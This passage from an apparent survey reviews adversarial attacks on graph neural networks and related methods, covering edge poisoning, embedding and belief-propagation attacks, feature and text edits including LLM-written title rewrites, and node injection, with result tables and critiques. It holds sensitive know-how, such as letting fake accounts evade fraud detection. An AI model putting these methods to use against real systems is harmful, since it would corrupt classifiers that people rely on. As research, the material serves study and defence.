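About 87% of the changes either link nodes of different classes or separate nodes of the same class. All of DICE's changes do that, but DICE does far less damage, so the choice of particular nodes must matter a great deal. Zügner and Günnemann could not find out what distinguishes the chosen nodes. The added edges tended slightly to join nodes that had few neighbours and had been far apart, but their degrees, distances and centrality overlapped so heavily with those in the clean graph that a defender could not use these measures to pick them out.

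### Training and attacking in turns

Metattack makes one flip at a time and does not reconsider it. PGD avoids this by giving every pair of nodes a fractional value $s$ that can rise and fall, and Xu and colleagues extended it to models that the owner retrains. With the signs arranged so that the attacker raises the loss, their min-max attack looks for

$$\max_{s} \; \min_{W} \; \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_i(s, W)$$

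where $W$ stands for the model's weights and $s$ has to stay within the budget. The program alternates between the two sides. It trains the weights for 20 steps on the current fractional graph, then holds them fixed while it takes one PGD step on $s$.

Holding the weights fixed, which was the error in the toy example, is justified here if the owner minimises the same loss that the attacker maximises. At the weights that minimise a loss, a slight change in the weights leaves that loss almost unchanged, so the second term of the meta-gradient disappears. But a real owner minimises the loss on the labelled nodes, while the attacker wants to raise the loss on the unlabelled ones, so the second term can be large.

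With 5% of the edges changed, the attacks caused these error rates:

| Attack | Cora, clean weights | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, clean weights | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 29.6% | 31.2% | 39.7% |
| Min-max, cross-entropy loss | 26.4% | 30.8% | 34.1% | 37.5% |
| Min-max, Carlini–Wagner loss | 26.0% | 30.5% | 34.7% | 39.6% |

After retraining, the min-max attack was about a point ahead on Cora and slightly behind on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues caution that the comparison is not quite fair, because the retrained weights came from the alternating procedure and may have been poorly trained, which would add errors that the edges did not cause. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes alternating optimisation as weaker than running an evasion attack and training the victim on the result.

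Meta-PGD keeps PGD's fractional values but replaces its gradient with the meta-gradient. In each round, it trains a model on the current fractional graph, differentiates through that training, adjusts all the values and projects them back onto the budget. After the last round, it samples 100 sets of whole edge flips that fit the budget and keeps the most damaging set.

This lets the attacker revise early choices. Suppose that two false edges would each make the classifier mislabel the same group of papers. Metattack might add the first and later find a third edge that has the same effect as both, but it has already used part of the budget. In Meta-PGD, the first edge's value can fall back to zero as the third's rises. The number of training runs in Meta-PGD also depends on the number of rounds, whereas Metattack needs a new run for every flip.

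Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Meta-PGD was often stronger than Metattack but harder to run. The search could stall when all values started at zero, so they sometimes started it from edges found by attacking another model. They also report that attacks using meta-gradients almost always beat evasion attacks reused for poisoning. They tested Meta-PGD mainly on defended models.

### Poisoning embeddings learned without labels

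An attacker can also poison transductive models other than GNNs, such as DeepWalk. DeepWalk learns an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each node. Nodes that often appear close together on random walks get similar embeddings. DeepWalk learns these embeddings without labels, so the attacker has no classification loss to raise. The attacker also cannot differentiate through the random sampling that produces the walks.

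Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, avoided both training and sampling. They relied on an earlier proof that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to compressing a matrix. Let $D$ be the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal, so that $P = D^{-1}A$ gives the chance that a walker moves from one node to another in one step. The matrix is $\log(\max(M, 1))$, entry by entry, with

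$$M = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b} \left( \sum_{r=1}^{T} P^r \right) D^{-1}$$

The sum covers walks of up to $T$ steps, $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the sum of all degrees, and $b$ is a constant from DeepWalk's training procedure. An embedding with $K$ numbers per node can preserve only the $K$ largest singular values of this matrix, which measure the strength of its main patterns. The loss of the best possible embedding is the square root of the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

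Suppose the singular values are 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the embedding keeps the two largest. The loss is $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.4$. A flip that changes the values to 4, 3, 2 and 1 raises the loss to $\sqrt{4+1} \approx 2.2$. An attacker who knows how a flip changes the singular values can therefore judge it without training anything.

Recomputing those values for every candidate would be slow, so Bojchevski and Günnemann approximate them. They solve $Au = \lambda Du$ once on the clean graph, then use the same formula as GF-Attack to estimate how each flip changes the eigenvalues $\lambda$. The new eigenvalues give upper bounds on the singular values of $M$, and the attacker uses these bounds in place of the exact values. This step ignores the logarithm, but over 20,000 random candidates on Cora, the resulting scores still had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss, compared with 0.11 for a simpler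 gradient-based method.

The attack scores the candidate edge flips and makes the best ones all at once, which takes a few seconds on these graphs. On Polblogs, adding 6% more edges reduced classification performance by more than 23%.

The attacker's edge changes also damaged other methods. The next table shows the percentage change in F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, after the attacker deleted 500 edges (6.3% of the edges in this version of Cora and 13.6% in Citeseer). The baseline deletes the most central edges.

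| Method trained on the poisoned graph | Cora, attack | Cora, baseline | Citeseer, attack | Citeseer, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | −4.7 | −1.2 | −11.5 | −2.3 |
| node2vec (a variant of DeepWalk) | −3.5 | −0.6 | −10.2 | −1.0 |
| Label propagation | −9.0 | −2.7 | −6.3 | −3.2 |
| GCN | −2.3 | −0.6 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The GCN figures are noisy. On Cora, deleting 250 edges hurt the GCN more than deleting 500 did, under both the attack and the baseline. For the other methods, deleting more edges nearly always did more harm, and the attack beat the baseline by a wide margin.

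The researchers also attacked single nodes by approximating the change in the target node's embedding and looking for the edge flips that most reduced its classification margin. They tried every node in Cora as a target and allowed three more flips than the node had edges. On average, the attack caused misclassification in 78% of cases, while random flips did so in 34%. Random flips never succeeded against high-degree nodes.

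### Poisoning belief propagation

Security companies have long used another family of methods, collective classification, to find malware and fake accounts. These methods spread reputation scores from known nodes to unknown ones along the edges. Wang and Gong (2019) attacked one of these methods, linearised loopy belief propagation (LinLBP), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*.

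LinLBP separates positive nodes, such as fraudulent accounts, from negative ones. Every node $u$ starts with a score $q_u$, which is $\theta$ for a known fraudster, $-\theta$ for a known honest user and 0 for anyone else. The final scores $p$ satisfy

$$p = q + w A p$$

where $w$ is a fixed weight, the same for every edge. Each node's final score is thus its starting score plus $w$ times the sum of its neighbours' final scores. The method classifies a node as negative if its final score is below zero. Both $\theta$ and $w$ are settings chosen in advance, so LinLBP has no learned weights to corrupt. The attacker changes the graph through which the labels spread.

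In an invented example with $\theta = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, two added links are enough to make LinLBP misclassify a fake account. The account is unlabelled and its only link is to a known fraudster, so its score is 0.10. Adding a link to a known honest user lowers the score to zero, and a second such link lowers it to −0.10, which LinLBP classifies as honest.

Wang and Gong's attacker wants a chosen set of fraudulent accounts to pass as honest at the lowest total cost. Each edge has its own cost. Linking two fake accounts is easy because the attacker owns both, while linking a fake account to an honest one may require breaking into the honest one first. Varying the cost by edge is more realistic than using a budget that counts every change equally. The attack also limits the number of edges that can change at each node.

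To make the problem solvable, Wang and Gong let edges take fractional values and used a penalty based on the targets' scores instead of requiring every target to escape detection. Their program then alternates between choosing edges and recomputing the scores.

In tests on three real graphs with artificial fraudsters and a large Twitter graph with real ones, the attack often raised the share of targets that escaped detection from 0 to above 90%. The attack remained effective when the attacker had to guess the settings, used a substitute set of labels, or saw only 20% of the graph.

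The same edges also fooled other methods, including GCNs and DeepWalk. Nettack did better against GCNs, for which it was designed, and Wang and Gong's attack did much better against collective classification. Adversarial edges therefore transfer between quite different methods, but an attacker still does better with a surrogate that resembles the victim.

### Features from language models

Most of the GNNs in these experiments used simple features, such as a list of the words in each paper. Many newer systems feed the text to a language model and use its output as the features. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested whether this makes GNNs harder to poison. They combined eight ways of producing such features with three GNNs and ran six edge attacks on four graphs.

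Features from a language model should give some protection against false edges. If the language model reads only the text, false edges cannot alter its output, and better features let the GNN rely less on the edges.

The next table shows a GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. The accuracies on the clean graphs are calculated from the reported accuracy under attack and the reported relative drop. TAPE prompts GPT-3.5 to explain each text, and a smaller language model turns the text and explanation into features. The language models E5-Large and LLaMA-2, which is much larger, produce features directly from the text. Products is a sample of an Amazon network of items that customers bought together, and Tape-arxiv23 is a sample of computer science papers from 2023 or later.

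| Graph | Simple features | TAPE | E5-Large | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% → 74.6% | 81.7% → 78.0% | 84.4% → 80.6% | 81.6% → 77.4% |
| PubMed | 86.2% → 74.1% | 93.1% → 84.9% | 93.1% → 84.7% | 87.9% → 73.1% |
| Products | 65.9% → 63.8% | 85.8% → 84.3% | 85.0% → 83.2% | 83.7% → 81.8% |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 57.7% → 51.0% | 74.5% → 71.3% | 73.1% → 70.0% | 71.5% → 64.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that language-model features make GNNs much more robust, citing a 39.78% relative gain in accuracy over simple features on Tape-arxiv23, or about 20 percentage points. The language-model features were already nearly 17 points ahead before the attack, so most of the gain comes from better classification in general and only about three points from better resistance to false edges.

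Not all language models help. On the poisoned PubMed graph, the GCN's accuracy fell further with LLaMA-2's features than with simple features, and ended slightly lower. Ma and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is because LLaMA-2's features group papers by class no better than simple features do. With either set of features, 76% of a paper's nearest neighbours in feature space had the same class as the paper, compared with 92% with TAPE. ModernBert also did worse than simple features on the poisoned Cora graph.

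GraphSAGE was the most robust of the three types of GNN. With TAPE's features on PubMed, it lost only 0.4% of its accuracy.

Language models may have seen Cora and PubMed, including the papers' topics, during their own training. Tape-arxiv23 is a partial check on this, because its papers are newer than many of the models. On relative drop, simple features compared better with the language models there than on the older graphs, as one would expect if leaked answers had helped the language models. Ma and colleagues then trained E5-Large on varying amounts of test data from Tape-arxiv23. Leakage raised its accuracy under attack but hardly affected the relative drop, and E5-Large kept its advantage without any leakage.

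The attacks were probably not the strongest possible. The attacker knew the graph, the texts and some labels, but not which language model or GNN the victim used, and did not adapt the edges to either. Changing 20% of the edges in Cora lowered the accuracy of the GCN with simple features by only 6 points. In Zügner and Günnemann's experiments, changing 10% of the edges in Cora-ML lowered a GCN's accuracy by 18 points or more. Differences between the datasets and the GCNs' settings may explain part of that gap, but an attacker who computed meta-gradients through the victim's own features could well do more damage than these tests showed.

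## Changing node features and text

Apart from Nettack, the attacks described so far change only edges. An attacker can also leave the edges unchanged and alter what the nodes contain, such as the words in a paper or an account's profile.

### Budgets for words, numbers and text

Cora's usual word features are binary, so a budget simply counts flips.

Continuous features, such as a user's age or a vector from a language model, need a different limit. Capping the number of changed entries does little to restrict an attacker who can change one entry by any amount. Researchers therefore limit the size of each change, the number of nodes changed, or both.

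When nodes carry raw text, the attacker edits the text, which an encoder chosen by the model's owner turns into a vector. Replacing one word can change every number in that vector, so it makes more sense to limit the edits than the change in the vector. Ma, Wang and Yan poison GNNs that use language-model features by editing text at three levels: characters (typos), words (synonyms or misspellings) and sentences (paraphrases or distracting additions). Limiting the number of edits doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives, since adding the single word "not" can reverse it.

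### Reading the best word from a gradient

A feature change reaches other nodes because a GCN mixes each node's features into the scores of its neighbours. In Nettack's linear surrogate, the scores are $\hat{A}^2XW$, so the effect of word $i$ in paper $u$ on the target $t$ is easy to isolate. If $c$ is the leading wrong class, the derivative of its lead over the true class $c_t$ is

$$\Upsilon_{ui} = \left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{tu} \left( W_{ic} - W_{i c_t} \right)$$

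The first factor is the weight of paper $u$ in the target's scores, and the second is how much more the word favours the wrong class than the true one. Suppose the second factor is 3 for some word. In the chain of four papers $t$–$k$–$w$–$x$, adding the word to $t$ raises the wrong class's lead by 1.25, adding it to $k$ raises the lead by 1.02, and adding it to $w$ raises it by 0.41. Adding it to $x$ has no effect.

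The surrogate's scores are linear in $X$, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing an entry from 0 to 1, though it can be very inaccurate for a whole edge. (If another wrong class overtakes $c$, the attacker does even better than predicted.) The flips also don't interact. An attacker who may change only words can therefore sort them by gradient for each wrong class, take the best permitted flips, and keep the most damaging set. This set is guaranteed to be optimal only against the surrogate, because the real GCN has a ReLU and its owner may retrain it.

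The second factor depends on the two classes but not on the particular target, so attacks on different targets should often change the same words. Zügner and colleagues found this when they attacked Cora-ML, where the ten most frequently changed words in each class accounted for roughly half of all word changes.

They also compared attacks that changed only words, only edges, or both, measuring the effect on the surrogate with its weights fixed. Changing edges raised the wrong class's lead more than changing words did, and combining them worked best. This is probably because one false citation brings in all the words of another paper, while one word flip brings in a single word. The comparison depends on counting one word change as equal to one edge change, and an author may find it much easier to add ten words to an abstract than one irrelevant citation.

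### Choosing nodes by random walk

An attacker who wants to harm many nodes must choose whose features to change. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who knows the graph but cannot see the model's weights or predictions. The attacker may change at most $r$ nodes, none with a degree above $m$. The degree is capped because someone with a few bot accounts on a social network is unlikely to control a celebrity's account. The attacker adds the same small shift $\epsilon$ to the features of every chosen node, and the model's weights stay fixed.

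Their selection rule uses a random walk that moves from a node to one of its neighbours or stays put, all with equal probability. Let $M_{ji}$ be the chance of moving from $j$ to $i$ in one step. For a GCN with $L$ layers that takes plain averages over neighbours, the expected effect of node $i$'s features on node $j$'s scores is proportional to $[M^L]_{ji}$, the chance that a walk from $j$ ends at $i$ after $L$ steps. This result assumes that every path through the network's ReLUs is open with the same probability, independently of the others. With a further assumption that labels and errors follow the same distribution at every node, the expected rise in the loss from shifting node $i$ is a constant times

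$$I_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[M^L\right]_{ji}$$

The constant depends on the model but is the same for every node, so the attacker doesn't need it to rank the nodes. This rule is called RWCS (random walk column sum). In the chain of four papers with $L=2$, the two middle papers score 1.19 and the two end papers score 0.81.

RWCS increased the loss, as expected from its derivation, but increasing the loss turned out to be the wrong goal. As the shift grew, the loss of a GCN on Citeseer rose almost linearly, while its accuracy soon stopped falling. The highest-scoring nodes often influence the same targets, and increasing the loss on a target that is already misclassified does not lower accuracy further.

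A corrected version, GC-RWCS, counts targets instead of adding up influence:

1. For each target, list the 30 nodes with the most influence on it.
2. Choose the permitted node that appears on the most lists.
3. Discard the lists that contain this node, on the assumption that their targets are now misclassified.
4. Rule out the chosen node's neighbours as candidates, and repeat from step 2.

In the experiments, the attacker changed 1% of the nodes (27 papers in Cora) and shifted 2% of their features by a fixed amount. The table shows accuracy with the degree cap set to the lowest degree among the best-connected 10% of nodes. The GCN had two layers, and JK-Net, a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers, had seven.

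| Nodes chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, JK-Net | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JK-Net | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 72.9% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Random choice | 81.3% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 60.8% | 82.0% | 75.9% |
| Highest degree | 78.2% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 78.9% | 63.4% |
| RWCS | 79.5% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 60.8% | 79.8% | 70.7% |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5% | 52.7% | 65.1% | 46.6% | 77.3% | 62.1% |

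The largest drop in accuracy, 33.5 points, was for JK-Net on Cora. The GCN lost only about 7 points on Cora, and choosing the best-connected permitted nodes worked just as well against it. The correction matters, since uncorrected RWCS was no better than random choice against JK-Net on Cora and Citeseer. A stricter degree cap weakened the attack. With the cap set at the lowest degree among the top 30% of nodes, JK-Net was still 59.1% accurate on Cora under GC-RWCS.

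The attack uses more information than its description suggests. To choose $\epsilon$, the researchers used a model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to find the most important features and the direction in which to shift each one. They argue that a real attacker could get such coarse information from knowledge of the subject. This is plausible for a feature like age, but less so for the signs of 28 word features in Cora.

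### Influence maximisation

The same problem appears in marketing, where a company wants to give free samples to a few people so that as many others as possible adopt a product. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, made the connection precise. Under the same assumption about ReLUs, shifting a set of nodes $S$ causes the model to misclassify node $j$ when

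$$\sum_{i \in S} \left[M^L\right]_{ji} > \theta_j$$

The threshold $\theta_j$ is the node's original margin divided by how strongly the shift $\epsilon$ favours the wrong class. A confident prediction therefore has a high threshold, and an effective shift lowers it.

The attacker does not know the thresholds, so the method treats them as random. If they are uniformly distributed up to some value $a$, maximising the expected number of errors means maximising

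$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \min\left( \sum_{i \in S} \left[M^L\right]_{ji},\; a \right)$$

The cap $a$ keeps the attacker from choosing more nodes to influence a target that is already influenced enough. Suppose $a = 0.01$, as in the experiments, and the attacker has chosen a node with an influence of 0.30 on target $p$. Adding another node with an influence of 0.20 on $p$ gains nothing, while adding one with an influence of 0.02 on a target not yet influenced gains 0.01. RWCS, the special case with no cap, would choose the node with an influence of 0.20.

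This objective is submodular, meaning that each additional node helps less as the set grows. Adding the best node at each step is therefore guaranteed to produce a set whose value is within a constant factor of the best possible. The guarantee also holds for other threshold distributions if higher positive thresholds are never more likely than lower ones. The researchers trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora and found that this condition held for most of the nodes they examined.

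They report that a uniform and a normal distribution both beat every earlier strategy in 15 of 18 combinations of graph, model and degree cap. The lead over GC-RWCS was usually less than three points and at most about five. Other changes in the set-up apparently mattered more, since GC-RWCS itself reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 70.0%, compared with 78.5% in the 2020 experiments. This time the feature shift came from 20 separately trained GCNs, so it did not depend on the model under attack, but training them still required labels.

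Both attacks use the same shift for every node, whereas *GAIM* (2024) lets the shift vary between nodes. It scores a node by checking, for each neighbour, whether any permitted change to the node's features would alter the neighbour's prediction. With a linear surrogate, this check becomes a linear program, which is quick to solve.

### Whether anyone could write the text

Adding a fixed amount to Cora's features can produce vectors that no paper could have. For example, an absent word has an entry of 0, which becomes −1 if the attacker lowers it by 1. A binary attack avoids this problem, since an author can usually include a given list of words somewhere in an abstract. Removing words is harder if the paper is about what they describe.

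The gap is wider for vectors from language models. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Intruding with Words* when they tried to turn optimised vectors back into text. Their attacker added new nodes to the graph while the model's weights stayed fixed. They used an encoder whose vectors all have length 1, and kept the optimised vectors at that length. A program trained to invert the encoder then searched for text that would produce each vector. Such programs can recover about two thirds of short ordinary texts.

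The resulting text preserved almost nothing of the optimised vectors. Encoding it again gave vectors whose cosine similarity to the intended ones averaged 0.14 on Cora and 0.06 on PubMed, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Giving a vector length 1 is evidently not enough to make it correspond to a real text, because real texts occupy only a small part of the space of such vectors.

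The next table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora and PubMed under the strongest version of each attack. In the third row, the optimisation also rewarded vectors that resembled those of normal text, which raised the similarity to 0.67 on Cora and 0.59 on PubMed.

| What the attacker inserts | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.9% |
| Text recovered from optimised vectors | 71.4% | 59.0% |
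| Text recovered from vectors kept close to normal text | 65.8% | 58.6% |
| Text that GPT-3.5 wrote from a prompt | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| The optimised vectors themselves | 31.1% | 38.3% |

On Cora, more than half of the damage disappeared once the attacker had to supply text, and the recovered text was still incoherent. When GPT-3.5 was asked for papers that were off-topic, dissimilar to their neighbours or spread over several topics, the text it wrote was readable but did much less harm. *Navigating the Black Box* also attributes the weakness of text attacks to the need for readability, since an attacker who ignores it has a much larger space to search.

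Lei and colleagues got a better balance by optimising a list of words and asking a language model to write text that includes them. This method depends on the defender also using word features, and it transferred poorly to other encoders. Attack results based on freely optimised vectors therefore measure the model's sensitivity to its input more than the danger from an attacker who can only submit text.

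### Rewriting titles with a language model

An attacker can avoid the problem of inverting vectors by editing the text from the start. BadGraph, introduced by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, uses a language model to change a target's text and edges together. The attacker sees the graph and its texts but knows nothing about the model under attack and never queries it. For each target, the attack goes as follows:

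1. A GNN that the attacker trains finds the five nodes least similar to the target.
2. A language model picks the target's most relevant neighbour, and the attacker deletes that edge.
3. The language model picks the least related of the five dissimilar nodes, and the attacker links the target to it.
4. The language model takes a keyword from the new neighbour's title and rewrites the target's title to include it and fit the new neighbour's topic, keeping some of the original words.

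In one example, the target was a paper on separating mixed signals. The language model replaced the target's link to another paper on the same problem with a link to one on type systems in genetic programming. The attack needs two queries to the attacker's own language model per target, at a cost of about $0.0009.

Chen and colleagues tested the altered graphs on five GNNs with three kinds of text features. They also tested two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B, which classified nodes directly from a description of each node's text and surroundings. The next table shows accuracy on the targets. Its results for GNNs use features from SBERT, a small language model that turns sentences into vectors.

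| Graph | Model | No attack | Title only | Edges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 87.1% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 56.0% |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 86.0% | 64.3% | 70.2% | 39.9% |
| Cora | DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 25.6% | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| arXiv | GCN | 67.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% | 59.3% |
| arXiv | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.6% | 44.3% | 55.6% | 22.9% |
| Products | GCN | 87.3% | 86.4% | 84.0% | 77.6% |
| Products | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.1% | 60.2% | 75.2% | 55.8% |

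The headline 76.3% performance drop is a relative figure for DeepSeek-V3 on Cora, equal to about 55 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 also planned these attacks, but they worked about as well when Qwen-Plus or LLaMA 4 planned them.

The two kinds of change reinforce each other. For the GCN on Cora, the new title lowered accuracy by 7 points and the new edges by 9, but together they lowered it by 31. This is partly because both point to the same wrong topic. When the researchers took the keyword and the false edge from different nodes, GraphSAGE's accuracy on Cora fell only to 62.6%.

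BadGraph outperforms earlier attacks mostly because it can edit the title. When it changed only edges, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 78.1%, compared with 79.0% under random false edges and 77.3% under a simple rule based on degree. Those baselines could change two edges per target but no text.

The titles also make the results hard to interpret. On Cora and arXiv, the models received no text except the title, so rewriting it replaced all their information about the paper's content. A real paper would still have its abstract. The language model was also told to make the new title fit a different topic, and the new edge supported that topic. A careful human reader with the same information might well choose that topic too.

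The evidence that the attack is hard to notice is also weak. Attacking 1,000 papers in the arXiv graph barely changed the average homophily, but the attack altered only 0.17% of the edges, too few to move the average much. Someone who knew a paper's original title would notice the change at once.

Text edits are a fairer test of the model when they preserve meaning. Ma, Wang and Yan designed their edits to do this and trained the GNNs on the edited texts. GNNs with language-model features resisted the edits much better than GNNs with simple features. Combining text edits with false edges did more damage than either alone, as in BadGraph.

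## Adding new nodes to the graph

Opening a new account on a social network is much easier than linking two strangers, which requires breaking into an account or persuading one of them. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang et al., 2019) therefore studies attackers who add fake nodes and leave the existing nodes and edges unchanged.

Adding a new node is easier for an attacker when nobody else has to agree to its links. On Facebook, real members still have to accept a fake profile's friend requests. In a citation network, a new paper can cite any existing paper without permission, and each reference gives the cited paper a new neighbour.

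### The enlarged matrices

An attacker who adds $m$ nodes to a graph of $N$ nodes produces

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B^{\top} \\ B & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix}$$

The block $B$ records links between fake and real nodes, and $C$ records links among the fake nodes. The original $A$ and $X$ stay unchanged. The attacker chooses how many nodes to add, along with their links and features. In a poisoning attack, the fake nodes may also have training labels. Budgets usually limit the number of fake nodes and the links per node, and often keep each feature within the range found in $X$.

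The choices of a fake node's links and features depend on each other. The node has no effect until the attacker links it to another node, and the damage a link does depends on the features. Li and colleagues note that their fast edge attack, SGA, does not work for adding nodes, because it searches the target's neighbourhood and a new node is not yet in any neighbourhood.

Each false neighbour has more effect if the attacker can choose its features. In the averaging example, where the target and its two neighbours each score +1, an attacker who can only link to existing papers that score −1 needs four of them to make the average negative, while an attacker who can write a paper that scores −4 needs only that one.

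Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, proved that in a linear GCN with fixed weights, an attacker can replace any false edge between $u$ and $v$ with a new node linked to both, whose features have the same effect on $u$. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more damage. With equal budgets, the best injection attack is therefore at least as harmful as the best attack that changes edges between existing nodes. The comparison favors injection because it counts a new node, its links and all its features as one change.

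### Before or after training

If the attacker adds the fake nodes before training, the owner trains on the enlarged graph, which still contains every test node, so the setting remains transductive and the attack is a poisoning attack.

If an attacker adds nodes after training, the model has to process a graph it was not trained on, even when the targets are old nodes. As with false edges, an owner who only wants to classify the original nodes can reuse the saved predictions or ignore every node added after training. Neither defence works if the owner has to account for legitimate new nodes, but in that case the graph is no longer fixed.

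### NIPA: choosing links and labels

Sun and colleagues' attack, NIPA, poisons the graph before training and aims to lower accuracy overall. It uses reinforcement learning to build the attack one link at a time:

1. Pick a fake node.
2. Pick any other node, real or fake, and link the two.
3. Choose a class label for the fake node.
4. Train a simulated classifier on the result. The reward is 1 if its error on a validation set has risen and −1 otherwise.

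Splitting each move into separate choices, as in RL-S2V, shortens the search. With 28 fake nodes added to Cora-ML, the program scores about 2,900 options per move instead of 556,000 combinations.

Letting the attacker choose the fake nodes' labels is a strong assumption, because these nodes join the labelled training set. It is plausible where users label themselves, as when authors choose a subject category for their own papers, but much less plausible where a fraud team assigns the labels.

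Fake nodes have as many links on average as real ones, so adding 5% more nodes adds about 10% more edges. The table gives a GCN's accuracy after retraining. The random attack adds random links, and the adapted FGA chooses links by gradient.

| Attack | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 10% | Cora-ML, 5% | Cora-ML, 10% | PubMed, 5% | PubMed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 77.3% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
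| Random | 74.5% | 71.5% | 82.0% | 75.6% | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| FGA, adapted | 71.0% | 66.9% | 79.5% | 76.2% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| NIPA, random labels | 67.8% | 63.0% | 76.3% | 72.1% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| NIPA | 66.3% | 62.0% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 76.5% | 69.0% |

Choosing the labels added at most about two points to the damage in these tests. Random injection at 10% lowered the GCN's score on Cora-ML by nearly ten points, which suggests that much of the harm came from something other than carefully chosen links.

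The fake nodes' features are a likely cause of NIPA's strength. NIPA gives each fake node the average features of the real nodes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, without optimising them. In a sparse word vector the averages are close to 0, and the noise moves about a third of the entries by more than 1, although Sun and colleagues describe the result as similar to the clean features. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, rebuilt NIPA and reproduced its strength with such features. When they adapted it to attack a trained model and made the Citeseer features binary, like those of real papers, it did about as well as random injection.

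Sun and colleagues also state that the fake nodes appear only during training. If they removed these nodes before testing, all the damage came through the learned weights.

### GANI: fake nodes that look ordinary

Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, designed a global poisoning attack whose fake nodes have realistic features and degrees. It adds no training labels and no links between fakes, and it builds the fake nodes one after another:

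1. Copy the number of links from a randomly chosen real node, up to twice the average degree.
2. Pick a class at random and give the fake node that class's most common words, as many as an average node has. For continuous features, use the average of the non-zero values in that class.
3. Search for the most damaging neighbours outside that class with a genetic algorithm, which keeps 40 candidate sets of links and improves them for up to 100 rounds.

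GANI's search scores each set of links by how many nodes a linear surrogate misclassifies. Many sets tie, because one fake node rarely changes more than a few predictions. GANI breaks ties by choosing the set that most reduces the real nodes' share of same-class neighbours. A false link lowers this share most at nodes with few links, so this rule favours links to those nodes.

The next table gives accuracy after retraining on graphs with 5% fake nodes. Jaccard is the similarity filter introduced earlier as JacGCN. SimPGCN is a GNN that also uses feature similarity when it combines information.

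| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, random injection | GCN, GANI | Jaccard, GANI | SimPGCN, GANI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.6% | 83.0% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| Citeseer | 72.9% | 72.5% | 70.3% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Cora-ML | 85.4% | 85.0% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 81.0% |
| PubMed | 86.5% | 86.5% | 83.9% | 84.1% | 87.3% |

Random injection barely reduced accuracy here, whereas in Sun and colleagues' test the same share of random nodes lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by more than three points. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap fits the suspicion that NIPA's noisy features and false training labels cause much of its damage. GANI's strength comes mainly from its links. With random features and optimised links, it reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 79.5%, compared with 83.0% when it used its own features and random links.

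GANI used the surrogate's predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes. When Fang and colleagues gave it the true labels, accuracy on Cora fell further, to 74.9%.

To test whether the fake nodes could be detected, Fang and colleagues ran DOMINANT, an outlier detector that flags nodes whose links and features it cannot reconstruct well. If 5% of the nodes were fake, they took the same number of nodes from the top of DOMINANT's ranking, and none of them was fake. They conclude that the attack is unnoticeable.

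Their figures point to a different weakness. A detector that guesses at random would give a fake node a higher outlier score than a real one half the time. DOMINANT did so only 32% of the time on Cora and 20% on PubMed, so the fake nodes looked more typical than most real ones. A defender who searched for suspiciously typical nodes would do much better than chance on those two graphs. In addition, all fake nodes built for the same class have identical features. On Cora that means 124 fake papers with only seven different word lists, which a search for duplicates would find at once. (Fang and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to the features.)

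### G-NIA: one node with one link

Tao and colleagues limited the attacker to one fake node with one edge, added after training while the model's weights stay fixed. They argue that this is more realistic than poisoning with labelled fake nodes, since an attacker may not know how the owner assigns labels.

OPTI tests how well an attack can do by adding a fake node when computation is no obstacle. For each target node, it treats the fake node's features and link as free variables and adjusts them by gradient to make the true class's lead as small as possible. Where the choices are discrete, OPTI adds random noise to the candidates' scores and passes them through a sharpened softmax, so the results are nearly discrete but still have gradients.

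OPTI fooled a GCN on 100% of nodes in a sample of Reddit posts, 98.6% in a sample of Amazon products and 95.0% in Citeseer. In the Citeseer test, the fake paper could have as many distinct words as the wordiest real one. When it had only an average number, success on the test nodes fell to 87.0%.

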